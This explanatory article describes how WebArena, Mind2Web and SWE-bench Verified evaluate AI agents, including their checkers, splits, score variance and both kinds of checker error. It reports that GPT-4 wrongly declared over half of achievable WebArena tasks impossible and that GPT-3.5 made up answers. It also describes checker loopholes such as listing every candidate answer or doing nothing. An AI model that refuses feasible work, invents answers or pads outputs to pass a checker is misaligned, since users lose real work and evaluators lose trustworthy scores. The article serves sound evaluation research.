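# WebArena, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified: what they measure in LLM agents and how their splits differ

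## What are the three benchmarks, and what does a score on them count?

WebArena, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified are benchmarks for AI agents. Each is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for marking the results. The first two are about using websites, and SWE-bench Verified is about repairing software. All three date from 2023 or 2024, and researchers and companies have used them to compare agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All three give scores as percentages, but they count different things. A pass in WebArena means that an agent completed a task on a working copy of a website, a pass in Mind2Web means that it predicted what a person had clicked and typed, and a pass in SWE-bench Verified means that its change to a program passed a set of tests.

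### An agent at work

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes an online shopping task in which a customer wants to know "When was the last time I bought shampoo". A language model cannot find out on its own because it only produces text. It needs a *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the model that writes its prompts, gives it tools, stores earlier events, retries after errors and ends the attempt at some limit. The model and scaffold together are the *agent*.

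The scaffold first gives the model an *observation*, the shop's home page, often as text in which every link and button has a number. The model responds with an *action*. If the text contains "[1582] Add to Cart", the action "click [1582]" presses that button. For the shampoo question, the model might open the account page, then the list of orders, then the newest order. If it finds no shampoo there, it might go back, open the next most recent order, and find the shampoo and the date there.

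Each action is a *step*. The agent here took five steps in the browser and then gave an answer, and some scaffolds and benchmarks would count the answer as a sixth step. The whole sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*. A second attempt could follow a different trajectory, for example by going straight to the order list's web address, and still end with the right date.

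Zhou and colleagues describe this as a loop. At step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on the user's request, the current observation $o_t$, and all earlier observations and actions. The action moves the website from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a new observation. The state includes the shop's whole database, most of which never appears on the page, so an agent can change something without the change appearing in its next observation.

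*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. Leaderboards and press releases tend to lead with the model's name, but the scaffold can greatly affect the score. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports results for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the original SWE-bench. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold that only retrieved some files for the model, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR.

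### Who made them, and why

Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University created WebArena. They objected that many test environments of the time were simplified versions of real sites or collections of saved pages, and that many scored an agent by comparing its actions with a reference list, whether or not it completed the task. After reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, they chose to build a shop, a discussion forum, a site for developing software together and a system for managing a shop's content. Anyone can host these sites, fill them with the supplied data and reset them to the same starting point. The 812 tasks come from 241 *templates*, sentences with blanks that the researchers filled in different ways. In 2023 the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample. The software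 company ServiceNow has since released WebArena-Verified, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes as the same setting with audited tasks and reference answers, and deterministic checkers.

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) at Ohio State University built *Mind2Web* to provide data for a "generalist" agent that would work anywhere on the web, because an agent that copes with a handful of sites may be useless on the next one. They chose 137 websites popular in the United States, from 31 domains under five broad headings: travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, thought up tasks and carried them out in a browser that recorded every action and saved every page. In this *offline evaluation*, an agent receives the saved pages and predicts the next action without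 carrying it out. This allows testing on a great variety of real pages, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that takes another valid route can fail simply because the recording does not contain it.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago introduced the third benchmark in *SWE-bench* (2023). They observed that the usual programming tests for language models consisted mostly of self-contained problems with solutions a few lines long, which professional work rarely resembles. They collected 2,294 *issues* (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 projects in the programming language Python on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, along with the human-written change that had resolved each issue. On average, the codebase had 438,000 lines and the human fix changed about 33 of them. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved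 1.96% of the issues.

Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how far its models could act on their own, but found that some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. With the SWE-bench authors, it had 93 software developers screen a large sample, and in August 2024 it released the 500 tasks known as SWE-bench Verified. The top score has since risen to 97.00%, listed for Claude Opus 5 in a scaffold called Mini-SWE-agent on Vals AI's now-archived leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified*, on September 1, 2026. By then OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and *contamination*, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data.

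The three designs differ most in what happens after the agent has chosen an action.

| | WebArena | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main description | Zhou and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Jimenez and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Task source | Authors' requests, from templates | Crowd workers' tasks on real sites | GitHub issues with known fixes |
| Number of tasks | 812 | 2,350 | 500 |
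| What the agent sees | Web address, open tabs, current page | Saved page, correct earlier actions | Issue text and code, but not the tests |
| What it may do | Click, type, scroll, use tabs, open addresses | Click, type or select on one element | Edit the code |
| What counts as success | Answer or site state passes a check | Every step matches the recording | All the task's tests pass |
| Do actions take effect? | Yes, on a copy of the site | No | Yes, in a copy of the code |
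| What is held out | All tasks are for testing | 1,341 test tasks: new tasks, new websites, new domains | All tasks are for testing; training data from other repositories |

The last row concerns *splits*, the parts of a dataset that its makers set aside for training or for one kind of test. Mind2Web has 1,009 training tasks in addition to its test tasks. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues took the training examples from 37 other projects. Despite these precautions, a company that trains a model on whatever it finds on the public web may still include the test tasks in its training data.

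### What the success rate counts

All three benchmarks produce a *success rate*. With $N$ tasks, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the checker marks task $i$ as passed and 0 if it does not,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{passed tasks}}{\text{all tasks}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

The *checker* is the program, the test suite or another language model that decides whether an agent passes a task. WebArena's 14.41% from 2023 means 117 passes in 812 tasks. The denominator can vary because not everyone runs the full set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a research group that tracks AI progress, covers the 484 of the 500 tasks that the group could validate on its own computers.

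Every $y_i$ is 0 or 1, so it doesn't record partial progress. An agent that finds the right shampoo order but stops without giving the date scores the same as one that never leaves the home page. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) measures partial progress by splitting each task into subgoals that a reviewer can verify and computing, after every step, the share the agent has reached. The agent that found the right order might score two thirds. When Gan, He and colleagues reviewed failed runs, they found that some had made substantial early progress. Mind2Web scores single steps as well as whole tasks, and the two scores can differ widely. On websites it had seen in training, one of the models that Deng and colleagues trained got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of whole tasks.

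The success rate does not include cost, so it would be the same at a hundred times the price. Vals AI lists cost and time in separate columns, where the 97.00% for Claude Opus 5 comes with an average of $1.29 and nine and a half minutes per task. Cost matters to buyers, and to researchers who want to know whether a new method scores higher because it is better designed or just because more money was spent running it.

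A score can also miss side effects. If the agent in the shop cancels an open order by mistake and then reports the correct date for the shampoo, a checker that looks only at the answer will mark a pass. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separately measuring the share of tasks in which an agent breaks none of a list of constraints, such as bans on exposing personal data and on performing destructive operations. SWE-bench Verified does cover one kind of damage, since some of its tests check whether a fix has broken features that used to work.

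Scores also depend on chance. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and most published scores come from one attempt per task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve configurations of model, scaffold and sampling temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The success rates of a single configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Setting it to zero should in theory remove that randomness, but the runs still differed.

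Two runs of a web agent can have almost the same success rate but disagree on a meaningful fraction of the tasks, as *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out. Relatedly, *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that on 45 SWE-bench tasks with four attempts at each, the share of tasks solved at least once was 19.4 points above the average success rate across all four attempts.

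*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* defines an agent's consistency on task $t$ as $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent passes the task, and averages this over all tasks. Two agents can have the same 50% success rate but different consistency. An agent that passes the same half of the tasks every time has a consistency of 1, because $\hat{p}_t$ is always 0 or 1, while an agent that passes every task in half of its runs has a consistency of 0. Retrying a failed task may help with the second agent but not with the first.

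### When a pass is evidence of ability

So far the checker's verdicts have gone unquestioned. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions that must hold before a pass says anything about what an agent can do. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the checker reports a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. Put together, they form a chain:

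$$\text{ability} \iff \text{task completed} \iff \text{checker reports a pass}.$$

The shampoo question shows how each link can break. If the shop's home page greeted the customer with a banner, "You last bought shampoo on March 3", an agent could copy the date without opening a single order. The checker would be right to accept this correct answer, but task validity would fail because the task would no longer test whether the agent can search an order history. If there were no banner but the checker accepted any answer containing "March 3", an agent could pass by listing every date in the year. The task would then be sound, but outcome validity would fail.

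Real cases can be hard to classify as failures of either task validity or outcome checks. Zhu and colleagues describe τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent using GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues use the case to illustrate a failure of task validity, but their detailed findings list it under violated checks on outcomes. Either classification seems defensible, because doing nothing is the right result for those requests, but an agent can far too easily reach it by accident.

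Failures of outcome validity come in two kinds, and they pull the score in opposite directions. A *false pass* is a failed task that the checker marks as passed. A *false fail* is a completed task that it marks as failed. Counting both as shares of all tasks,

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true completion rate} + \text{false passes} - \text{false fails}.$$

If an agent completes 60 tasks out of 100, and the checker rejects 8 of those and accepts 5 of the others, the reported rate is 57%, even though 13 verdicts are wrong. Correcting only one kind of error can therefore make the score less accurate. Gan and colleagues rechecked the failed runs of four agent setups on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, and found that successes wrongly marked as failures had lowered the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. They did not recheck the passes, so their corrections could only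 raise the scores.

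## What does WebArena ask an agent to do, and how does it check the result?

WebArena checks whether an agent has completed its task, so it needs websites where the agent can do so. Live websites are poorly suited to this because their content changes between tests and many use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that block automated visitors. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a small set of websites from open-source software and filled them with data from real sites.

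### The websites and their users

The shop, OneStopShop, has about 90,000 products in more than 300 categories, with prices, descriptions, photos and reviews. The forum imitates Reddit and has 127,390 posts and 95 subforums. The third site is a copy of GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. Its 300 projects range from popular ones with many open issues to small personal ones. The fourth site is the back office of a different shop, where the owner can edit products, look up customers and produce sales reports. It runs on the same software as OneStopShop, Adobe Magento, but uses Magento's sample data.

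WebArena also includes a map of the northeastern United States, a calculator, a scratchpad for notes, the user manuals for GitLab and Magento, and an offline copy of English Wikipedia from May 2023. Many of the subforums are about cities in the northeast, so tasks can require both the forum and the map. In one of the most elaborate tasks, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map and write the route into a file on GitLab. Researchers cannot always set up all of these resources. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the tasks in WebArena-Verified, the audited version of the benchmark, because its researchers could not download the Wikipedia copy that the other 23 need.

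On each of the four main sites, the agent starts logged in as an existing user. The shop's customer has placed more than 35 orders in two years. The GitLab user maintains several popular projects and some private ones, the forum user posts and comments a lot, and the shop owner can change anything in the back office. These histories allow questions about a user's own activity, such as the one about shampoo, which can be answered only from that customer's orders.

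Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that contains the site's software and database. To undo an agent's changes, a researcher deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Tasks that only look up information don't require a reset. According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), researchers must reset the sites before each agent evaluation. That still leaves hundreds of tasks between resets. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues object that changes from one task persist into the next and can contaminate later results. For example, if an agent buys shampoo by mistake during an earlier task, the correct answer to the shampoo question changes but the reference answer doesn't, so an agent that reads the order history correctly will fail.

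### From 241 templates to 812 tasks

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves after exploring the sites, with some ideas from ChatGPT. Each task had to take more than one or two actions, so "click the science subreddit" was too simple, but posting a greeting there was allowed. They also wanted unusual tasks, and often got them by adding a condition to an obvious one, such as requiring a new Reddit account to be identical to the user's GitLab account.

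Finally, they turned each task into a template. For example, the account task became "create a SITE1 account identical to my SITE2 one", and each way of filling in the two blanks makes a new task. Each template produced between three and four tasks on average.

Tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" means making a personal copy of one GitLab project, which takes a few clicks. For "Fork all repos from Facebook", which comes from the same template, the agent has to find all of Facebook's projects and copy them one by one. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 completed every task in only four of the 61 templates they examined. Tasks from the same template are still more alike than tasks from different templates, which affects how much evidence 812 results provide.

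The tasks fall into three categories:

- *Information-seeking* tasks need an answer in words, such as "Compare walking and driving time from AMC Waterfront to Randyland".
- *Site navigation* tasks need the agent to end up on the right page, for example the one that lists the code changes waiting for the user's review.
- *Content and configuration* tasks need the agent to change something, as in "Delete the reviews from the scammer Yoke".

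*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives counts for a very similar division in WebArena-Verified: 325 tasks require the agent to retrieve information, 113 to navigate, and 374, nearly half, to change the state of a site.

The same report breaks down the results of NorthCUA-Pro, a publicly released model that passed 600 of the 812 tasks (73.9%). The site counts also match those in *SkillAny* (2026) for the original WebArena.

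| Site | Tasks | NorthCUA-Pro's passes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 187 | 135 | 72.2% |
| Store administration | 182 | 151 | 83.0% |
| GitLab | 180 | 131 | 72.8% |
| Map | 109 | 77 | 70.6% |
| Forum | 106 | 89 | 84.0% |
| More than one site | 48 | 17 | 35.4% |

Tasks that span several sites are by far the hardest, but there are only 48 of them, or 6% of the benchmark, so an agent could fail them all and still score 94%. The map is officially a tool for use with the other sites, but more tasks use only the map than use only the forum.

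### What the agent sees

At every step, the agent receives the address of the current page, a list of the open tabs and the content of the active tab. Researchers can choose to provide that content as HTML (the code from which a browser builds the page), a screenshot (for models that accept images) or an *accessibility tree*. The accessibility tree is a compact text version of the page that lists its useful elements, much as a screen reader presents them to a blind user. Zhou and colleagues gave their own agents this tree, in which each line has an element's ID number, followed by its role, such as "button", and its label.

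Researchers can also limit the content to the *viewport*, the part of the page that fits in the browser window. WebArena's sample script does this with a window of 1280 by 720 pixels. An agent then has to use steps to scroll down long pages. Without the limit, a long page may not fit in the model's input.

The choice between a screenshot and the tree affects which tasks are easy, and this alone can change a model's score. A screenshot shows which of two chairs is red, but the tree includes the colour only if somebody put it in the text. In a long table of orders, a model can copy a customer's name exactly from the tree, whereas it might misread small print in a screenshot.

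### What the agent can do

WebArena's twelve basic actions copy what a person does with a mouse, a keyboard and a browser.

| Where the action applies | Actions |
|---|---|
| Page | Click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll, do nothing |
| Tabs | Open a new tab, close the current one, switch to another |
| Addresses | Go to an address, go back, go forward |

The prompt for the original agents adds a "stop" command, which ends the attempt and submits the answer if the task requires one.

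An agent can point to an element by its position on the screen or by its ID, and using the ID is much easier. A window of 1280 by 720 pixels has 921,600 points, and a model that clicks slightly outside a button will press something else or nothing. With IDs, the model picks an element from a list, which is a *classification* problem. If the page has 80 elements, there are 80 possible clicks. The model can still choose the wrong button, but it doesn't have to work out the button's coordinates.

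WebArena's formal definition allows an agent to use everything it has seen and done so far. But at each step, the 2023 scaffold gave the model only the task, the current page, the open tabs and its previous action, so it had no record of the pages it had already read. GPT-4 sometimes failed to use the information it did receive. On one task, it kept typing "DMV area" into a search box that already contained those words, and eventually ran out of steps.

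The scaffold ended each attempt after 30 steps, or earlier if the model produced three invalid actions in a row or repeated the same action more than three times on an unchanged page. Other researchers set their own limits, and some let one step contain several actions, so step counts from different papers may not be comparable.

### How the checks work

For information-seeking tasks, WebArena compares the agent's answer $\hat{a}$ with a reference answer $a^*$. Two people worked out each reference answer separately, and a third settled any disagreements. WebArena can compare the answers in three ways.

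The strictest is *exact_match*, which accepts only an answer identical to the reference. In one task, the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations, and the answer has to be "Samantha Jones". *must_include* accepts any answer that contains the reference. For example, when the agent must find the name and email address for a given phone number, its answer must contain both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com".

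*fuzzy_match* uses a language model, originally the June 2023 version of GPT-4, to judge the answer. The model is prompted to help a teacher grade a student's answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and only "correct" counts as a pass. This is useful when the right answer can be written in many ways, such as "2h58min", "2:58" or "2 hour 58 minutes" for the length of a walk. The model must also check that the agent hasn't mixed up the walking and driving times, which a search for the two numbers would miss.

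Zhou and colleagues tested this judge on 900 dates and 900 durations written in various formats, and it made no mistakes. However, only 49 of the 82 tasks that need the judge have a date or a duration as their answer. As a broader test, they checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Later researchers have not always used the same judge. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges, and OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, a program that scores a related benchmark with WebArena's checks, uses GPT-4o. Published scores can therefore come from different judges, even though the tasks and reference answers are the same.

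For the other two categories, a small program inspects the state of the websites. A *locator* first fetches the relevant information by querying the site's database, calling its API, or running a line of JavaScript that selects part of a page. The program then compares the result with the required text, again using exact_match or must_include. For example, when the task is to open the list of code changes assigned to the user, the locator fetches the address of the current page, which has to match the reference address exactly.

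Some tasks combine several checks. Each gives 1 or 0, and OpenJarvis describes the result as a product:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} \times r_{\text{address}} \times r_{\text{page}} .$$

WebArena multiplies together the scores of only the checks that the task specifies, so a single 0 makes the result 0. *Secure-CUA* (2026) likewise says that a task succeeds only when the agent satisfies all its requirements.

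ServiceNow later replaced most of these checks in WebArena-Verified. According to its comparison of the two versions, exact comparisons suited to each type of data replace must_include and the language-model judge, and a check of the browser's network traffic replaces the inspection of pages.

### One task from instruction to verdict

One example instruction is "Post to ask 'whether I need a car in NYC'". The agent starts on the forum, logged in as its user. The instruction doesn't name a subforum, so the agent has to work out that there is a suitable one, called "nyc". It might open the list of subforums and click on "nyc", or go straight there by typing the address. It then clicks the button for a new post, types a title and a question, and submits them. Once the post is up, the agent issues the stop command, and it doesn't need to give an answer.

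The checker then takes over:

1. It looks at the last state of the site and finds the address of the latest post.
2. It opens that page and runs a line of JavaScript that copies the text of the post.
3. It checks that the address contains "/f/nyc", which is true only if the post is in the right subforum.
4. It checks that the text contains "a car in NYC".

If both pieces of text are there, the agent passes. The result doesn't depend on how the agent got to the subforum, how many mistakes it made or how long it took. If the agent posted the question in the Boston subforum by mistake and then reposted it in the right one, it would still pass, because the checker reads only the latest post.

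The checker looks for fixed phrases rather than judging what the question means. It passes "Do I need a car in NYC?", but it would also pass "I have a car in NYC", which isn't a question. It fails "Do I need a car in New York?", although most people would accept it. Fixed phrases are easy to check and give the same verdict every time, but they only roughly measure whether the agent did what the user wanted.

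### Tasks that cannot be completed

Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible. One asks for OneStopShop's contact number, which appears nowhere on the site. Others require a permission the user doesn't have or a function the site doesn't offer. The correct response is "N/A" or an equivalent. These tasks test whether an agent will say it can't do a task or make something up.

Zhou and colleagues don't give the number of these tasks in their main description, but it follows from their results. In one experiment, GPT-4 passed 8.63% of the achievable tasks, 77.78% of the unachievable ones and 11.70% of all tasks. If $U$ is the number of unachievable tasks,

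$$11.70 = 8.63\left(1-\frac{U}{812}\right) + 77.78\left(\frac{U}{812}\right),$$

and so

$$U = 812 \times \frac{11.70-8.63}{77.78-8.63} \approx 36 .$$

The other results also fit a total of 36 unachievable tasks. For instance, Google's text-bison-001 model passed 27.78% of them, which is 10 out of 36. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) puts the total at 161, but GPT-4's overall score in the experiment would then have been about 22%.

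An agent that answered "N/A" to every task without opening a page would therefore score 36/812, or 4.4%, slightly below the 5.05% that text-bison-001 scored overall in 2023.

The original agents' instructions told the model to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. With this instruction, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the achievable tasks impossible. Zhou and colleagues then removed the instruction and ran the agent again. The following counts are calculated from their percentages.

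| GPT-4's passes | 776 achievable tasks | 36 unachievable tasks | All 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 67 (8.63%) | 28 (77.78%) | 95 (11.70%) |
| Without the sentence | 101 (13.02%) | 16 (44.44%) | 117 (14.41%) |
| Change | +34 | −12 | +22 |

Without the sentence, GPT-4 gave up less often and completed about 50% more achievable tasks. It also failed to recognise 12 impossible tasks that it had recognised before. For the 16 it still got right, it explained unprompted why it couldn't do what the user wanted. The overall score went up because there are over twenty times as many achievable tasks as impossible ones. It is less clear whether the agent became more useful, because a user may well prefer an agent that gives up too early to one that makes up an answer, such as a phone number.

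The sentence had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5. With the same step-by-step reasoning as GPT-4, it passed 71 tasks with the sentence and 50 without it. Nearly all of the loss was on the unachievable tasks, where it fell from 21 passes to 3. Without the sentence, it rarely identified a task as impossible, and tended to make up an answer or repeat invalid actions until the attempt ended. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was 24 tasks with the sentence and 67 without it.

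### How well people do

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues asked five computer science graduate students to do one task from each of 170 templates. The students completed 133 of the 170 tasks (78.24%) and took 110 seconds per task on average. They did worse on information-seeking tasks (74.68%) than on the rest (81.32%), and they recognised every unachievable task in their sample.

The students had read much the same instructions as the original agents, including the advice about impossible tasks, so the fair comparison for their 78.24% is GPT-4's 11.70%, rather than the 14.41% usually quoted. The choice of figure made little difference in 2023, when the gap was so large, but agents now score close to the students, so a difference of a few points matters.

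More careful people would have scored higher than the students' 78.24%, and an agent could too, because half of the students' failures were misunderstandings or unfinished work. They gave a distance when the task asked for a travel time, left out an email address, or filled in only part of a product form. People without the students' training might have scored lower, since many of the tasks need some specialist knowledge. Zhou and colleagues point out that an average user may not know what a merge request is (a proposal to add code changes to a project).

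*VisualWebArena* (2024) is a related benchmark whose tasks depend on images. Seven college students set its human baseline of 88.7% on 230 tasks. Some gave up on a search after five or ten minutes, and many didn't look through all the pages of products to find the cheapest. A program can easily keep going, so the researchers expected that strong agents might outperform people on such tasks.

The students also worked on a different set of tasks from the agents. Their sample left out 71 of the 241 templates and counted each of the others once, whereas in the full benchmark a template with ten tasks counts ten times as much as a template with one. If the students did better on templates with few tasks, their score on all 812 tasks would have been lower, but nobody has measured it.

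The difference affects how a recent agent compares with the students. *cotomi Act* (2026) reports that its agent completed 80.4% of the tasks in the students' sample, which is above the students' score, and 75.7% of the full benchmark, which is below it. Three people checked every automatic verdict by hand to produce these figures. The paper gives the sample size as 179, but the original percentages fit 170 and not 179.

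## How often does WebArena's checker give the wrong verdict?

WebArena's checker makes mistakes in both directions: it accepts some wrong or padded answers and rejects some that most people would accept.

### Wrong answers that pass

One task asks which customer has a given phone number. An agent that can't find the number could pass must_include by copying out the whole customer list, because the list includes Sean Miller's name and email address. "It isn't Sean Miller, sean@gmail.com" would also pass, because the rule checks only that the name and email address appear. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks against a checklist of good practice and marked WebArena down on both points.

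The language model that judges open-ended answers makes other mistakes. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge accepted it. Zhou and colleagues had tested whether the judge could recognise durations in different formats, but this task also required it to add two durations and compare the total with the reference.

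Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct answer to them is "N/A". The checker also accepts an empty reply, so Zhu and colleagues report that an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena, the same share as one that always answers "N/A". An agent that crashes before it opens a page is scored as if it had recognised that these tasks can't be done.

The checks on a site's state also miss side effects. For example, an agent asked to delete the scammer Yoke's reviews can still pass if it deletes another customer's reviews too.

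### Right answers that fail

Exact comparison causes the opposite error. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, where the correct answer is Acadia National Park. An agent that puts the name in a full sentence fails, because exact_match accepts only the name on its own. The forum check that rejects "New York" in place of "NYC" makes the same kind of error.

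Zhu and colleagues point out that WebArena's forum has a rate limit, a cap on how much a user can do in a given time, which can lock an agent out in the middle of an evaluation. WebArena doesn't handle lockouts separately, so the attempt counts as a failure. That verdict is correct, since the agent didn't complete the task, but the agent may well have been able to complete it without the limit. This is a failure of task validity, so a better checker wouldn't fix it.

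### Where the 5.2% figure comes from

Zhu and colleagues write in their introduction that WebArena overestimates agents' performance by 5.2% because of problems with its string matching. In their detailed findings, they give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and attribute it to both the language-model judge and answers that list every possibility. In their appendix, they describe the weaknesses and work through the MIT example, where the error came from the judge rather than string matching. They don't explain there how they measured the overestimate, including which agents they ran or how many answers they reread.

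The paper also doesn't specify what the 5.2% is a percentage of. It describes overestimates for two other benchmarks as "in absolute terms", meaning percentage points, but doesn't do so for WebArena. If the 5.2% is in percentage points, it amounts to about 42 tasks. If it means that scores are 5.2% higher than they should be, correcting a reported score of 60% would lower it by only 3 points, or about 24 tasks.

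The findings and the detailed assessment also contradict each other about the judge. The findings criticise WebArena for using a language model without validating its accuracy, but the detailed assessment credits WebArena with validating it.

The 4.4% for the do-nothing agent is easier to interpret, but it shows only how much an agent could gain from one loophole. A real agent that already recognises the impossible tasks gains nothing from it. So there is good evidence that false passes happen, but only weak evidence that they add 5.2% to a typical agent's score.

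### Experts against the rules

Lù and colleagues had experts review runs by several web agents and judge whether each run had completed its task, then compared these judgments with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rules. For WebArena, they sampled 100 tasks, stratified by site and type of check. Their published percentages are consistent with 78 test tasks for each of three agents and 76 for the fourth, or 310 runs in all. The counts below are based on these totals.

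| Model behind the agent | Passed by experts | Passed by WebArena's rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 of 78 (55.1%) | 24 of 78 (30.8%) | −19 |
| GPT-4o | 33 of 78 (42.3%) | 20 of 78 (25.6%) | −13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26 of 78 (33.3%) | 23 of 78 (29.5%) | −3 |
| Llama | 17 of 76 (22.4%) | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | −3 |

The experts scored all four agents higher than WebArena's rules did, but by very different amounts. These differences matter more than the average error because they can change the agents' ranking. The rules put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead by seven tasks.

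The reversal rests on a lead of only three tasks under the rules, and another set of runs might not reproduce it. A more serious problem is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet led Qwen2.5-VL by 17 tasks according to the experts but by one according to the rules. Anyone who relied on the rules would have thought the two agents were about equally good.

It isn't clear why Claude lost so much more than Qwen2.5-VL. Answer style may explain part of the difference, since agents that answer in full sentences will fail exact_match more often than agents that give a bare name. Qwen2.5-VL may also have had more false passes offsetting its false fails. The success rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

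Lù and colleagues report that, across all four agents, the rules had a *precision* of 79.0% and a *recall* of 53.8%. Precision is the share of runs passed by the rules that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of runs passed by the experts that the rules also passed. These figures are consistent with the following counts.

| | Experts: completed | Experts: not completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
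| Rules: pass | 64 | 17 | 81 |
| Rules: fail | 55 | 174 | 229 |
| Total | 119 | 191 | 310 |

$$\text{precision} = \frac{64}{81} = 79.0\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{64}{119} = 53.8\%.$$

About one pass in five was therefore false, which sounds like evidence that WebArena scores agents too high. But the rules also rejected nearly half of the tasks that the agents had completed. As shares of all 310 runs,

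$$\underset{\text{reported}}{26.1\%} = \underset{\text{completed}}{38.4\%} + \underset{\text{false passes}}{5.5\%} - \underset{\text{false fails}}{17.7\%}.$$

WebArena can therefore both overestimate and underestimate agents. The false passes raised the score by 5.5 points, which is close to Zhu and colleagues' 5.2%, though the match may be a coincidence because nobody knows how they got their figure. The false fails lowered the score by over three times as much. Repairing only the substring matching and the judge's leniency would have removed every false pass and lowered the reported score from 26.1% to 20.6%, further from the 38.4% of tasks that the agents completed.

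Lù and colleagues report that their expert annotators agreed with one another 89.3% of the time, so roughly one verdict in nine depended on who gave it. The rules disagreed with the experts on 72 of the 310 runs, or 23%. Two experts would probably have disagreed on some of those 72 too, but differences between people would explain only about half of them.

The checker's recall can't be 53.8% for every agent. If the rules rejected 46% of every agent's completed tasks, an agent that completed the whole benchmark would score only about 54%. Several agents now score over 70%, so the rules must reject far fewer of their completed tasks. One likely reason is that developers have learned what form of answer the checker expects and built it into their prompts. If so, some of the rise in WebArena scores since 2023 may come from better-formatted answers rather than better use of websites. Another possible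 reason is that the sample used to measure recall contained an unusually large share of tasks with strict checks.

Lù and colleagues measured error rates for four agents from early 2025, and the rates can be quite different for other agents. On WebArena-Lite, Gan and colleagues found that false fails made up less than half as large a share of all runs as in Lù and colleagues' study.

### ServiceNow's audit

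Most of these errors come from individual checks and reference answers, so fixing them doesn't require new websites. *WebArena Verified*, a workshop paper that ServiceNow presented in December 2025, describes an audit of all 812 tasks. The auditors kept the sites, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired checks that didn't match the task. ServiceNow then released the result as software in January and February 2026, according to its *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*.

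ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives an example of the comparisons that replace substring matching. The agent has to report the number of successful orders for each month from January to May 2023, and it returns five pairs of a month and a number, beginning with "Jan" and 12. Before comparing them with the reference, the checker converts "Jan", "Feb" and "March" to full month names in lower case and the counts to a standard number format. The checker has similar conversions for dates, prices, web addresses and map coordinates.

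This helps with both kinds of error. An agent no longer fails for writing "Jan" instead of "January". It also can't pass by copying out a long list that contains the right answer, because the checker compares the answer's structure as well as its contents. The checker doesn't use a language model, so the same answer always gets the same verdict.

For tasks that change a site, the WebArena paper describes checks of the *backend state*, the data held on the server rather than what the page shows. The released software makes these checks using a *network trace*, a record of the traffic between the browser and the site. The trace contains each request's web address and type, and the status of the server's response. When the task is to open a GitLab user's to-do list, for example, the checker looks in the trace for a visit to "/dashboard/todos". When an agent submits a form, the trace records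 the request and whether the server accepted it.

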